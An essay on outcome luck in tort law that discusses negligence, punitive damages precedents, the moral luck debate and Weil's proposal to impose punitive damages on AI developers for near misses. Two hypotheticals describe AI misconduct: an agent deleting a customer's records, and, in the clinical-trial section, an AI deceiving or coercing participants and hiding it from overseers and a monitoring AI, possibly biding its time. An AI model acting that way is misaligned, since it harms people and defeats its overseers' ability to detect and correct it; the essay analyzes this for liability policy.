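# Outcome luck in tort law and liability for AI near misses

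## What tort law requires before anyone has to pay

Tort law lets a person who has suffered a wrong sue whoever committed it, usually for money. It covers car crashes, medical mistakes, defective products, trespass and fraud, among many other things. The victim brings the case, unlike in criminal law, where the state does. The two sides don't need to have a contract with each other. *Torts as Wrongs* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) describes tort law as a way for victims of legal wrongs to seek recourse, through the courts, from the people who wronged them. Each American state has its own tort law, most of it made by judges, and the federal Constitution limits some awards.

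The most common tort is negligence, which is liability for damage caused by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff, the person who sues, has to prove four things. First, the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. Second, the defendant breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. Third, the breach caused the plaintiff's injury. As Herstein explains in *Legal Luck*, this usually means that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that a reasonable person would have foreseen it as a likely result. Fourth, the plaintiff suffered actual damage. Proof that the defendant put the plaintiff in unreasonable danger is not enough if the danger caused no injury. Most tort claims, negligence above all, are subject to this fourth element, called the harm requirement.

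Suppose two companies run the same unsafe AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer system without a person approving each step. Both have skipped the same safeguard. At the first company, the agent deletes a customer's records, and the customer loses $50,000. At the second, the agent begins the same deletion, but an engineer happens to be watching and stops it. The first customer can sue for $50,000, while the second has nothing to sue for, however careless the company was. This assumes that no contract settles the matter and that the court treats lost records as damage that negligence law covers, which American courts do not always do when the loss is purely financial. The companies' liability therefore depends on results they did not control. Philosophers call this outcome luck and dispute whether it is fair, as Goldberg and Zipursky (2007) recount in *Tort Law and Moral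 Luck*.

Criminal law comes closer to treating the two alike. In Herstein's example, a sudden gust of wind blows an assassin's bullet off target. The assassin is still guilty of attempted murder, though many legal systems punish the attempt less than the murder. Zipursky notes in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck* that luck reduces the failed murderer's punishment but eliminates the careless driver's tort liability. The parallel is loose because criminal attempt requires intent, and neither AI company intended to delete anything. Drunk driving is a closer match, since the police can arrest a drunk driver who has hit nobody.

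Strict liability makes defendants pay for damage they caused, however careful they were. Manufacturers face it for defective products in many places, as do people who carry on abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove fault but must still prove harm, because the rule exists to put the cost of an accident on whoever made the product or ran the activity, and without an accident there is no cost to assign. If a legislature made AI developers strictly liable tomorrow, the first customer would have an easier case, but the second would still have no case.

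### Why exposure to risk is not itself an injury

The second customer might answer that being put in danger was an injury. In *Unrealized Torts*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2002) examine claims of this kind, which people typically bring after a defendant has exposed them to something that may make them ill years later. They argue that tort law has no "inchoate" torts, the civil counterpart to criminal attempt, and that a plaintiff cannot avoid this limit by calling the heightened risk a harm. In their account, negligence law imposes a duty to take care not to injure someone, rather than a duty to avoid creating risks of injury, so a person who creates a risk has not breached a duty to the person at risk if no injury results.

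They leave some room for claims based on fear. In their view, a plaintiff who is afraid because they were exposed to an objective threat of physical harm or disease has a claim close to the old tort of assault. The customer of the second AI company, whose files were briefly in danger, would fall far short of that standard.

Goldberg and Zipursky admit that the absence of inchoate torts is hard to explain if tort law exists to deter, as the standard economic view holds, because the two AI companies need deterring equally. Goldberg and Zipursky find it easy to explain on their own theory, civil recourse, which holds that tort law lets people who have been wronged respond to the wrong, and that someone who has suffered no injury has nothing to respond to.

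The strength of this argument depends on whether Goldberg and Zipursky describe tort law correctly. Calnan (2012), in *The Distorted Reality of Civil Recourse Theory*, argues that they do not. He writes that from the late nineteenth century onward, judges reworked the old law of wrongs to deal with the social problems that industrial accidents brought into court, and that the result is a patchwork of moral and practical rules. He emphasizes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which Goldberg and Zipursky concede may be an exception to their theory but treat as marginal. Calnan criticizes the theory as a whole, not the harm requirement in particular. Still, if he is right, "there are no inchoate torts" fairly describes what judges have done but is a weaker argument about what they could do.

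### Where courts already look past realized loss

A person can be liable for trespass to land without causing any measurable loss. The leading modern example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes, Inc* (1997). Steenberg had sold a mobile home to a neighbor of Harvey and Lois Jacque. The private road to the neighbor's lot had a sharp curve and was covered in deep snow, so Steenberg asked several times to cross the Jacques' field. They refused each time, but Steenberg's employees plowed a path through the field and hauled the home across it. A sheriff's officer gave the assistant manager a $30 citation. A jury then awarded the Jacques $1 in nominal damages, a token sum recognizing that a right was violated, and $100,000 in punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish or deter.

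The trial judge threw out the $100,000 in punitive damages. Since 1917, Wisconsin courts had denied punitive damages to plaintiffs who received no compensatory damages, which make up for an actual loss, on the theory that society has little interest in deterring unlawful conduct that does no harm. The Wisconsin Supreme Court restored the award by making an exception for intentional trespass to land. It reasoned that the law treats every such trespass as actual harm because the owner has lost the right to keep others out, even if nobody can put a price on that loss. It added that a $30 penalty would leave Steenberg with a financial reason to do the same again.

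*Jacque* offers only limited support for punishing conduct that hurt no one, despite its 100,000 to 1 ratio of punitive to nominal damages. Steenberg intentionally violated the Jacques' right to exclude others from their land, which is the exact injury that the tort of trespass exists to prevent. The customer whose records survived has had no such right invaded.

In lost-chance cases, the injury is usually real, but it is hard to prove who caused it. Suppose a doctor carelessly misses a tumor, the delay cuts the patient's chance of survival from 40 percent to 25 percent, and the patient dies. The family cannot show that the doctor probably caused the death, since the patient would probably have died anyway. Some state courts let the family recover for the lost 15 percentage points, which comes to $150,000 if the death is valued at $1 million. These courts have accepted the important principle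 that compensation can be proportional to a probability, but they have mostly done so by relaxing the causation element in cases where the patient had already died or grown worse.

Medical monitoring claims come closer to making defendants pay for risk alone. In these cases, people who are not ill ask a defendant who exposed them to a toxic substance to pay for regular tests. State courts disagree about whether to allow such claims. Goldberg and Zipursky think judges should see them as requests for a court order, made before any tort is complete, requiring the defendant to fund the tests as they fall due. They say this would explain why judges have been reluctant to award healthy plaintiffs a lump sum.

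A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, before any injury occurs. The plaintiff generally has to show that serious harm is likely and that money paid afterwards would not repair it. If the second AI company planned to restart its agent without the safeguard, its customer could seek an injunction. The order would protect the records from then on, but the company would pay nothing for the earlier danger.

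### Punitive damages and the size of the danger

American courts consider what might have happened most openly when they award punitive damages. A court can add these only to a successful tort claim, so the second company would not owe them either. Carelessness alone is not usually enough. West Virginia's traditional rule, which the justices quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), is typical. It requires gross fraud, malice, oppression, or "wanton, willful, or reckless conduct". The first AI company would face punitive damages if, say, its managers knew that the agent tended to delete files and ran it anyway. Even then, the sums are mostly modest. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the justices noted that by most accounts the median punitive award is smaller than the compensatory award in the same case, and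 that many states cap the amount by statute.

The Constitution limits punitive damages through the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take property without due process of law. The Supreme Court has read the clause to rule out "grossly excessive" punitive awards, and four of its decisions show how far a jury may go beyond the plaintiff's actual loss.

TXO, a large oil and gas producer, had agreed to pay Alliance 22 percent of the revenues from a tract of about 1,000 acres. It then tried to force a better bargain by buying a worthless deed to the same rights for $6,000 and suing on the basis of that deed, knowing the claim was frivolous. Alliance's actual damages were the $19,000 it had spent defending the suit, and the jury added $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times as much. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award without a majority opinion. Justice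 Stevens, joined on this point by two colleagues, compared the $10 million with what Alliance would have lost if the scheme had worked. Alliance put that loss at $5 million to $8.3 million in royalties, and Stevens was willing to assume as little as $1 million. Those figures reduce the ratio of punitive damages to harm from 526 to between about 1.2 and 10.

Stevens also borrowed an illustration from West Virginia's highest court. A man fires a gun wildly into a crowd and, by chance, damages only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could reasonably award $10 in compensation and thousands of dollars in punitive damages. The same court, in reviewing recent punitive awards, had created a separate category for "really stupid defendants who could have caused a great deal of harm" but caused little. No passage in the four decisions comes closer to endorsing punishment for a near disaster, but even in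 this example the gunman must have caused some damage.

Three years later, in *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a punitive award as excessive for the first time in decades. An Alabama doctor had paid $40,750.88 for a new car and learned nine months later that it had been repainted before the sale. BMW's policy was not to disclose repairs costing no more than 3 percent of the price, and this one had cost $601.37. The jury awarded $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, which it calculated by counting similar sales across the country. Alabama's Supreme Court cut the $4 million to $2 million, and five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices found even that grossly excessive. They gave lower courts three guideposts: how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what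 civil penalties the state sets for similar misconduct. The $2 million was 500 times the doctor's loss, close to the ratio in *TXO*, but here the hidden repainting threatened neither him nor any other buyer with further harm.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003) tightened the second guidepost. Curtis Campbell had caused a crash in Utah that killed one driver and disabled another. His insurer, State Farm, rejected offers to settle for the $50,000 policy limit, assured Campbell and his wife that their assets were safe, and lost at trial for $185,849. Its lawyer then suggested that they put their house up for sale. State Farm eventually paid the full amount, but the Campbells sued it for fraud and emotional distress and were awarded $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The justices reversed, writing that few awards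 above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation will satisfy due process, and that the limit may be 1 to 1 where the compensation is already substantial.

The U.S. Supreme Court left an exception for an especially egregious act that happens to cause only a small economic loss, which seems to fit the man with the gun. Utah's court had justified the $145 million partly as a deterrent, reasoning that State Farm would be punished in only one of every 50,000 cases, so the rare award had to be large. The Supreme Court answered that this had little to do with the harm the Campbells had suffered.

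It was still unclear whose potential harm counts. Stevens had mentioned possible harm to other victims in *TXO*, and the majority in *BMW* had spoken of "any other BMW purchaser". The U.S. Supreme Court addressed the question in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), again by five votes to four. The widow of Jesse Williams, a heavy smoker, had won about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages for the company's deceit about the dangers of cigarettes. Her lawyer had urged the jury to think of all the other Jesse Williamses in Oregon. The majority held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the case. It reasoned that the company has no chance to show, for instance, that one of those people knew the risks, and that the jury can only guess how many there were and how badly they were hurt. The majority also specified that the potential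 harm a court may weigh against the size of the award is "harm potentially caused *the plaintiff*".

The majority still let juries consider danger to the public. It accepted that conduct which risks harm to many people is likely to be more reprehensible than conduct which risks harm to few, and that a lawyer might argue that conduct which hurt nobody else had still posed a grave risk to the public. A jury may therefore think worse of the defendant because of the public danger, but may not punish the defendant directly for the strangers' injuries. Justice Stevens, now in dissent, wrote that "this nuance eludes me", since a jury that raises an award because of the public danger is punishing the defendant for those injuries. He has a point, and the line has proved hard to enforce. When the case went back to Oregon, the state's supreme court found other defects in the instruction the company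 had asked for and gave it no relief, as the company's own lawyers relate in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams*.

Suppose the first AI company was reckless, and that the agent which destroyed $50,000 of one customer's records could easily have destroyed another $200,000 belonging to that customer and $500 million belonging to other customers. A punitive award of nine times the actual loss would be $450,000. If the court also counted the potential loss to the plaintiff, as Stevens did in *TXO*, nine times the total would be $2.25 million. The egregious-act exception might raise the award somewhat further. The jury could consider the $500 million when deciding how badly the company had behaved, but could not use it as the base for the award. The other customers could not make up the difference by suing, because none of them has lost anything.

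## The philosophical dispute over luck in liability, since 1976

The modern debate about outcome luck began in 1976, when the British philosopher Bernard Williams published "Moral Luck" and the American philosopher Thomas Nagel published a reply with the same title. Both started from what philosophers call the control principle, the idea that we should blame people only for what they control. Most people accept this principle in the abstract, but Williams and Nagel pointed to ordinary judgments that violate it.

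Keating (2006), in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, quotes Nagel's example of a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for the child's death. If no child appears, he will reproach himself only slightly, for neglecting the brakes. The negligence is the same either way. In another of Nagel's examples, a parent who has left the bath running with the baby in it knows, on the way upstairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if not.

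Williams was more interested in what we would lose by giving such judgments up. In his example, a truck driver who kills a child through no fault of his own still feels a regret that no bystander feels. Williams thought we would have doubts about a driver who got over it too quickly. In a passage that Herstein quotes, he argues that responsible agency is either "a fairly superficial concept" or one that we cannot purify of luck. Nagel took the same worry further. He argued that luck also affects people's characters and the situations they face, as with a judge who would have taken a bribe but was never offered one. If we subtract everything that luck has affected, he wrote, the responsible self shrinks to an "extensionless point". He did not claim to have resolved the conflict.

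Neither paper was mainly about tort law, which concerns who must pay as well as who is to blame. Someone could think that the two truck drivers are equally blameworthy but that only one of them owes a family anything. Much of the later dispute is about whether these two views are consistent.

### Two distracted drivers

The standard example comes from Waldron's *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss* (1995). Two drivers named Fate and Fortune pass through a shopping district, and each turns to look at a sale on men's shoes. Fortune looks back at the road a few seconds later and finishes his journey. Fate doesn't notice that the traffic has slowed, and he hits a motorcyclist, Mr. Hurt, who will spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair. Hurt sues for $5 million, which is enough to bankrupt Fate, while Fortune owes nothing.

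The lapse was ordinary. Keating cites a 1970 U.S. Department of Transportation study of "good" drivers in Washington, D.C., meaning those with no accident in the previous five years. On average they made at least nine different errors in five minutes of driving.

Baker (2008), in *Liability Insurance, Moral Luck, and Auto Accidents*, finds two complaints in the story. One is that $5 million is out of proportion to a glance at a shop window. The other is that Fortune did the same thing and pays nothing. Fixing one may not fix the other. Charging Fortune $5 million as well would end the inequality, but then two people would owe a disproportionate sum. Capping Fate's liability at $1,000 would fix the disproportion, but Fortune would still pay nothing and Hurt would get almost nothing.

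Luck also affects how much a careless person owes, because damages depend on the victim's health and income. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann (2006) call this "eggshell luck" in *Accident Law for Egalitarians*, after the victim with a skull as thin as an eggshell. The defendant must pay for that victim's whole injury.

Waldron considered one answer to the complaint about inequality, adapting an idea of the philosopher David Lewis about criminal punishment. On this view, Fate and Fortune entered the same lottery. Each exposed other people to a chance of injury, and himself to the same chance of having to pay for it, so the law treated them alike until the crash. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this does not address the size of the stakes. They also think the lottery is unfair to careful drivers. In their example, Fran always drives carefully and Ed always drives recklessly, but neither ever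 hits anyone, so tort law charges both nothing. Waldron called the lottery "macabrely appropriate", but saw no good reason to run it if victims could get their money some other way. He preferred a no-fault fund to which injured people would apply directly.

### Charging for the risk

A fund can also charge careless people according to the danger they created. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann describe a proposal of this kind from Schroeder's *Corrective Justice and Liability for Increasing Risks* (1990). Careless drivers would all pay for the expected harm of their conduct (the probability of an injury multiplied by its cost), whether or not they hit anyone.

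Suppose one in every 100,000 glances like Fate's causes a $5 million injury, so the expected harm of each glance is $50. Fate, Fortune and every other driver who glances away now each pay the same small charge of $50, and 100,000 such payments raise the $5 million for Hurt.

Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, work through a smaller case. Ten people drive, and each exposes each of the other nine to a 5 percent risk of an injury that would take $200 to compensate. Each risk has an expected cost of $10, so each driver owes $90 and the group owes $900. The 90 risks produce an average of 4.5 injuries, which also cost $900 in total. The fund therefore breaks even on average, but it would need reserves for a bad year.

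Handfield and Pisciotta build on the work of the philosopher David McCarthy, who holds that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them, and that anyone who infringes this right owes compensation. On this view, Fortune owes compensation to everyone he put at risk, but McCarthy argues that he may already have provided it by guaranteeing to pay in full for any injury he causes. That guarantee leaves the people around him with prospects no worse than before, and existing negligence law requires him to give it.

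The guarantee is worth only what the guarantor can pay. A $5 million claim bankrupts Fate, so his guarantee was never worth $5 million to Hurt. The guarantee also fails when the injury is death, as Handfield and Pisciotta recognize. In one of their cases, scientists inadvertently expose a hospital visitor to radiation that slightly raises her chance of a fatal cancer. No later payment could compensate her for her death, so Handfield and Pisciotta suggest paying her for the risk immediately.

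A risk-based fund would be hard to run because its administrators would need to know who was careless and how dangerous the carelessness was, whereas a court needs to know only who injured whom. Fortune is unlikely to report his own carelessness. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry raised a deeper problem about what the risk was. If someone plays Russian roulette with another person's head and the gun doesn't fire, we would normally say the risk was one in six, but someone who knew where the bullet lay would have put it at zero. Perry concluded that risk is not itself a plausible kind of harm.

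Handfield and Pisciotta accept this, but reply that imposing a risk can be a wrong without being a harm, and that the relevant risk is the one a reasonable person would have estimated at the time. The reply is fair, since negligence law already depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen. It works best for car accidents, where insurers have data on millions of cases. For an event that has never happened, two reasonable estimates, and the amounts owed under them, might differ by a factor of a hundred.

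### From moral luck to legal luck

All this effort is worthwhile only if the difference between Fate and Fortune is unfair. Enoch (2008), in *Luck Between Morality, Law, and Justice*, gives an unusually explicit argument that it is. By "legal luck" he means that a person's legal position depends on things they do not control. In outline, his seven steps are:

1. There is no moral luck. Two people who are alike in everything they control are equally blameworthy.
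2. If there is no moral luck, there should be no legal luck.
3. So there should be no legal luck.
4. Suppose it makes no moral difference whether the state does something or merely allows it, or whether it intends a result or merely foresees it. Then legal luck does not differ in any important way from plain luck that has legal consequences.
5. It makes no such difference.
6. So legal luck does not differ in any important way from plain luck with legal consequences.
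7. So plain luck should have no legal consequences either.

The last four steps go far beyond accidents. In Enoch's example of plain luck, two people in expensive suede jackets each stand by a pond, and a baby is drowning in one of the ponds. Where the law imposes a duty to rescue, one of them must ruin a jacket and the other need not. Enoch accepts that the law has some reason to make up even for differences like this, which it did not create. Many people who feel sorry for Fate would not go nearly that far. They can still oppose Fate's liability, because the case against it needs only the first three steps.

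Enoch doesn't defend the first step at length here. Enoch and Marmor (2007) defend it in *The case against moral luck*, where they try to explain away the opposing intuitions. For instance, we may treat a crash as evidence of how carelessly someone was driving, and mistake this for a judgment that the crash itself made the driver worse.

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people accept the first step, and the answer depends on how they ask. Nautilus describes a 2014 study by Heather Lench and colleagues, who reported that 90 percent of people reject moral luck as an abstract principle. Outcomes still affected people's judgments of particular cases. In one, a man on a bridge throws a brick onto a freeway without being able to see where it will land. Participants recommended a harsher punishment if the brick hurt someone, but they became more lenient after being asked to imagine how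 everyone might have escaped injury.

A 2010 experiment by Liane Young and colleagues, also described in Nautilus, suggests that people react to more than injury. In the scenario, a father tells his two-year-old son to wait beside a full bath while he answers the phone. Participants blamed the father more if the boy climbed in than if he waited, even when the boy usually obeyed and came to no harm. They seem to have blamed the father for wrongly expecting his son to wait.

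Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery found something similar in *No Luck for Moral Luck* (2019). When participants saw a lucky and an unlucky agent side by side, the great majority judged the two equally blameworthy. When each participant saw only one of the cases, the outcome did affect blame, apparently because people who read about a bad result thought it had been more likely all along. Outcomes affected judgments about punishment more than judgments about blame. This is good evidence that most people agree with Enoch about the first step once they compare the cases directly, but Kneer and Machery did not ask participants who should pay for Hurt's care.

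That makes the second step the weakest one, at least for tort law. Enoch supports it best in criminal law. If punishment should reflect blameworthiness even in part, there is some reason to punish equally blameworthy people equally. Similarly, he argues, equal intellectual merit is a reason to give two papers the same grade, even if one student tried harder. But a grade concerns only the student who receives it, whereas damages also go to someone who has lost something. To extend the argument to tort, Enoch relies on the intuition that it is unfair for the law to affect people's interests profoundly in ways unrelated to their moral status. But a court that lets Fate off also profoundly affects the interests of Hurt, who did nothing wrong.

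Herstein objects instead that the second step is too broad, because some legal positions barely affect anyone's interests, such as guilt under an obscure law that nobody enforces. The objection is correct but does not help Fate's critics much, since a $5 million judgment clearly affects Fate's interests.

Enoch can answer that he claimed only a *pro tanto* reason, which other reasons, such as Hurt's need, may outweigh. This answer preserves his argument but weakens it as an objection to compensation. The argument is stronger against damages that exceed the victim's loss, because Hurt does not need the excess to be made whole.

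### Defenses of liability for results

Goldberg and Zipursky argue that people can be responsible for a wrong without having controlled every relevant feature of the situation. They distinguish causal luck, which concerns whether careless conduct injures anyone and how badly, from compliance luck, which concerns whether someone who tries to be careful meets the legal standard, as a clumsy driver may not. They argue that causal luck follows naturally from their civil recourse theory, since, of two careless drivers, Fate injured Hurt and Fortune injured nobody.

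This is a strong reply to the complaint about inequality, because on their view a negligence suit is not a way of ranking careless drivers. It is a weaker reply to the complaint about proportion, where they have to appeal to the size of Hurt's injury. Their view can also justify some payments beyond compensation. If Fate had hit Hurt on purpose, he might reasonably have to pay more than Hurt's losses to redress that wrong. But the extra sum would still be redress for the wrong done to Hurt, and could not include a charge for endangering other people on the street.

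*What Is a Tort?* (Ramakrishnan 2026), published in the *Harvard Law Review*, challenges the basis of this defense, the idea that a tort is a breach of a duty owed to the plaintiff personally. The idea's most famous source is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). A railroad employee jostled a passenger, who dropped a package that turned out to contain explosives, and the blast knocked heavy scales onto Helen Palsgraf at the other end of the station. Chief Judge Cardozo refused to let her recover, reasoning that the railroad could not have wronged someone it could not foresee injuring.

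Ramakrishnan argues that torts are rules for identifying when a defendant is morally liable to provide a remedy, whether or not the defendant wronged the plaintiff. On this view, defendants are usually liable because they are responsible for damage that infringed the plaintiff's right against injury. If this is right, Fortune owes nothing because he damaged no one, and not for the reason Goldberg and Zipursky give. The article offers a different justification for the harm requirement and little support for its critics.

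The Oxford legal philosopher Tony Honoré defended liability for results in 1988 under a theory he called outcome responsibility. He argued that people take credit for good results that they owe partly to luck, and that someone who disowned every result influenced by luck would have few achievements left. They must therefore accept the bad results too, as a gambler who keeps the winnings must cover the losses. As Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann describe his view, our carelessness usually has no consequences for us and only rarely makes us liable, so good and bad luck roughly cancel out over a lifetime.

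The Canadian legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein found Honoré's argument optimistic, because someone whose first lapse causes a ruinous injury may never get the chance to benefit from offsetting good luck. The evidence on Washington drivers suggests that almost everyone has plenty of harmless lapses, but Fate cannot use his to compensate Hurt. Even if luck did even out in the long run, Honoré's argument would justify only compensation. Bets are settled on the actual result, so the argument gives no reason to charge anyone for a result that did not occur.

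Ripstein's own defense is that tort law has no reason to treat all careless people alike. He calls carelessness "one moral failing among others", and says a negligence suit is meant to decide who bears a loss. Fortune's glance caused no loss to assign, but Hurt lost the use of his legs, and someone has to bear the $5 million cost. That could be Hurt, Fate or the public, and Fate has a weaker case for avoiding it than Hurt does.

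This is probably the best answer to the complaint about inequality, because it explains both why Fate pays and how much. But once Hurt has received his $5 million, no loss remains to assign, so the argument cannot justify making Fate pay more. It also doesn't show that Fate should pay alone when a fund could share the cost. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann use this gap to argue that all careless conduct shows the same disrespect for other people's safety, so a fair system must impose some liability for creating risk, though not necessarily as much as for causing harm.

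Keating also starts from the need to place losses fairly, but he thinks negligence law places them on the wrong party. Large organized activities, such as trucking, predictably produce accidents, and negligence law attributes each one, more or less at random, to the individual whose lapse caused it. He prefers enterprise liability, a form of strict liability that charges accidents to the activity as a whole. Nagel had called strict liability irrational because, unlike negligence, it seemed to hold people answerable for luck alone. Keating replies that it holds them answerable for harm their own actions caused, whether or not they were at fault.

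In most years, a delivery company with 10,000 drivers will have close to its average number of injuries. If it pays for every actual injury, it therefore pays roughly what Schroeder's fund would have charged it for the risk, and no single driver faces ruin. This depends on scale, so a company that runs a single small risk of one enormous accident is in the same position as Fate or Fortune. Like Ripstein's argument, Keating's supports payment only for accidents that happened.

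### What insurance already does

Baker thinks philosophers have overlooked that liability insurance has already solved much of this problem. Nearly all American states require drivers to carry it. In fieldwork in Florida and Connecticut, he found that individual drivers almost never pay injured people out of their own pockets. Lucky drivers pay premiums too, so Fortune already contributes to the cost of other people's accidents.

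Insurance would remove the luck completely only if policies covered the whole liability and premiums depended on how carefully each person drives. Neither condition holds. When Baker wrote, a typical state required coverage of only $25,000 per injured person, and $100,000 had become a middle-class norm. Premiums depended much more on where the owner kept the car than on how carefully the owner drove. If Fran and Ed lived on the same street, they might pay similar premiums.

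He also found three groups who are more likely to pay something themselves: drunk drivers, people with substantial assets who bought too little insurance, and, less often, ordinary drivers who killed or very severely injured someone. He interprets the payments from drunk drivers as punishment. These payments still depend on luck, since a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone makes none.

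Waldron had deliberately left out insurance. He reasoned that if tort liability needs insurance to make it just, we should ask whether some other arrangement would work better. Baker objects that no working system of liability for car accidents has ever existed without insurance, so Waldron was comparing his no-fault fund with a hypothetical alternative. Baker is right on the policy question, but he has not shown that the underlying liability is fair, only that few drivers pay the full damages themselves.

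The protection also works better for Fate than for Hurt. If Fate carries $100,000 of coverage and Hurt accepts it in settlement, Hurt receives 2 percent of his $5 million. He might get a little more from Fate personally because the injury is so severe, but Baker finds that such payments typically cover far less than the remaining loss. Hurt bears the rest himself or relies on whatever health and disability insurance he has.

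## Weil's proposal to charge developers for catastrophes that did not happen

Economists who study tort law care mostly about the incentives people face before an accident, so the difference between Fate and Fortune matters much less to them. If the unlucky driver always pays the full $5 million, every driver who glances away faces an expected cost of $50, which equals the expected harm and what a risk-based fund would charge. A risk-neutral driver would take the same care under either system, but when only unlucky drivers pay, courts need to investigate only the accidents that happen.

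This argument assumes that the unlucky driver can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modeled injurers who cannot pay in full. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, the same as if the harm had been $30,000. In Shavell's model, an injurer spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p(x)* of an accident causing a loss *L*. Society is best off if the injurer minimizes *x + p(x)L*. But a risk-neutral injurer who is liable for any accident and has assets *y* smaller than *L* minimizes *x + p(x)y*, and so spends too little on care.

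Suppose that deploying an AI system creates a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and that its developer is worth $100 billion. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $200 million, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. A $500 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $1 billion of expected harm but save the developer only $100 million. The developer is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court would award, and so has no financial reason to buy the safeguard.

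Shavell found that the shortfall is smaller under negligence than under strict liability, because an injurer who takes reasonable care escapes liability. If the safeguard cost $150 million and courts treated its absence as negligence, the developer would buy it to avoid the whole $200 million, but it still would not buy the safeguard at $500 million.

In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability for harm done. A company that gets caught for one in four of its $1 million chemical spills should pay $4 million each time it is caught, so that it pays $1 million per spill on average. Multiplying damages doesn't help with a $1 trillion catastrophe, because a developer with $100 billion can't pay more than that. A severe enough catastrophe may also leave no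 court to issue a judgment. Any further payment has to come from a case in which the catastrophe did not happen.

### From Hanson's checklist to Weil's formula

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a version of this in a 2023 blog post, "Foom Liability". "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that people lose control of it. Daniel Filan described the idea in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of his AI safety podcast, AXRP. After an AI system caused some harm, a court would go through a list of warning signs and multiply punitive damages by a fixed factor for each sign present. If the factor were 2, the award for an incident with five signs would be 32 times the award for an incident with none.

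Gabriel Weil, a law professor now at the University of Houston, had discussed the post with Hanson and thought its purpose was to limit the discretion of judges and juries. He thinks the formula is fairly arbitrary. It gives every sign the same weight, and a court would still have to decide whether a system that was "sorta kinda self-improving" counted.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which nobody could pay compensation. He therefore proposes punitive damages to "pull forward" the liability for them. Courts would award these damages in near misses, cases where an AI system caused harm that could be compensated but could easily have caused a catastrophe. He would also make developers of advanced AI strictly liable, by treating their work as abnormally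 dangerous, and require them to carry liability insurance.

Weil's punitive damages would be a much bigger legal change than strict liability, which courts could adopt by extending an existing doctrine. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the paper, Weil concedes that courts now require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and that no precedent bases them on unrealized risks. He slightly overstates the second point, because in *TXO* Justice Stevens did count the royalties Alliance might have lost. But those were Alliance's own potential losses, whereas Weil wants to count everyone's. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to allow such damages.

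### The clinical trial

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It struggles to recruit participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them and hides this from the people in charge and from a weaker AI system assigned to monitor it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and they sue. The system was misaligned, meaning that it was not doing what its deployers wanted, but it revealed this in a limited way. A system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it could do far more damage, and the deployers could not have been confident that they were not deploying one.

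Each of 100 participants has suffered $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would divide the $2 billion among the participants, giving each $20 million in punitive damages. That is 200 times each participant's loss, far beyond the single-digit ratio that the U.S. Supreme Court normally allows.

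The division follows a formula that Weil sets out in a forum post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024):

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the punitive damages for one plaintiff.
- N is the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes, as a reasonable person with the defendant's information would have estimated it when the defendant trained or deployed the system. Here it is $2 billion.
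- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, here $100,000.
- CT is the total compensable harm from the defendant's conduct, here $10 million.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, or how far precautions against the injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
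- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Weil wants developers to expect to pay roughly N + CT, all the harm they should expect to cause. Compensatory damages cover CT. To collect N as well, the court awards each plaintiff a share of it, S, in proportion to their injury. Suppose N is $2 billion and a plaintiff suffered $100,000 of the $10 million in total injuries, or one hundredth. If every participant's injury has the same elasticity, EP/EA is 1, and S is $2 billion × 1/100 × 1, or $20 million.

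Now suppose that one participant was hurt mainly by a mix-up over doses, and that precautions against such mix-ups would have reduced the catastrophic risk by half as much as average. EP/EA is then 1/2, and this participant receives $10 million. If EA is an average over the 100 participants, weighted by their injuries, the other 99 receive about $20.1 million each and the developer still pays $2 billion. On this reading, the elasticities determine each participant's share but not the total the developer owes. The developer would owe the full amount even if preventing every injury in the trial would have done almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

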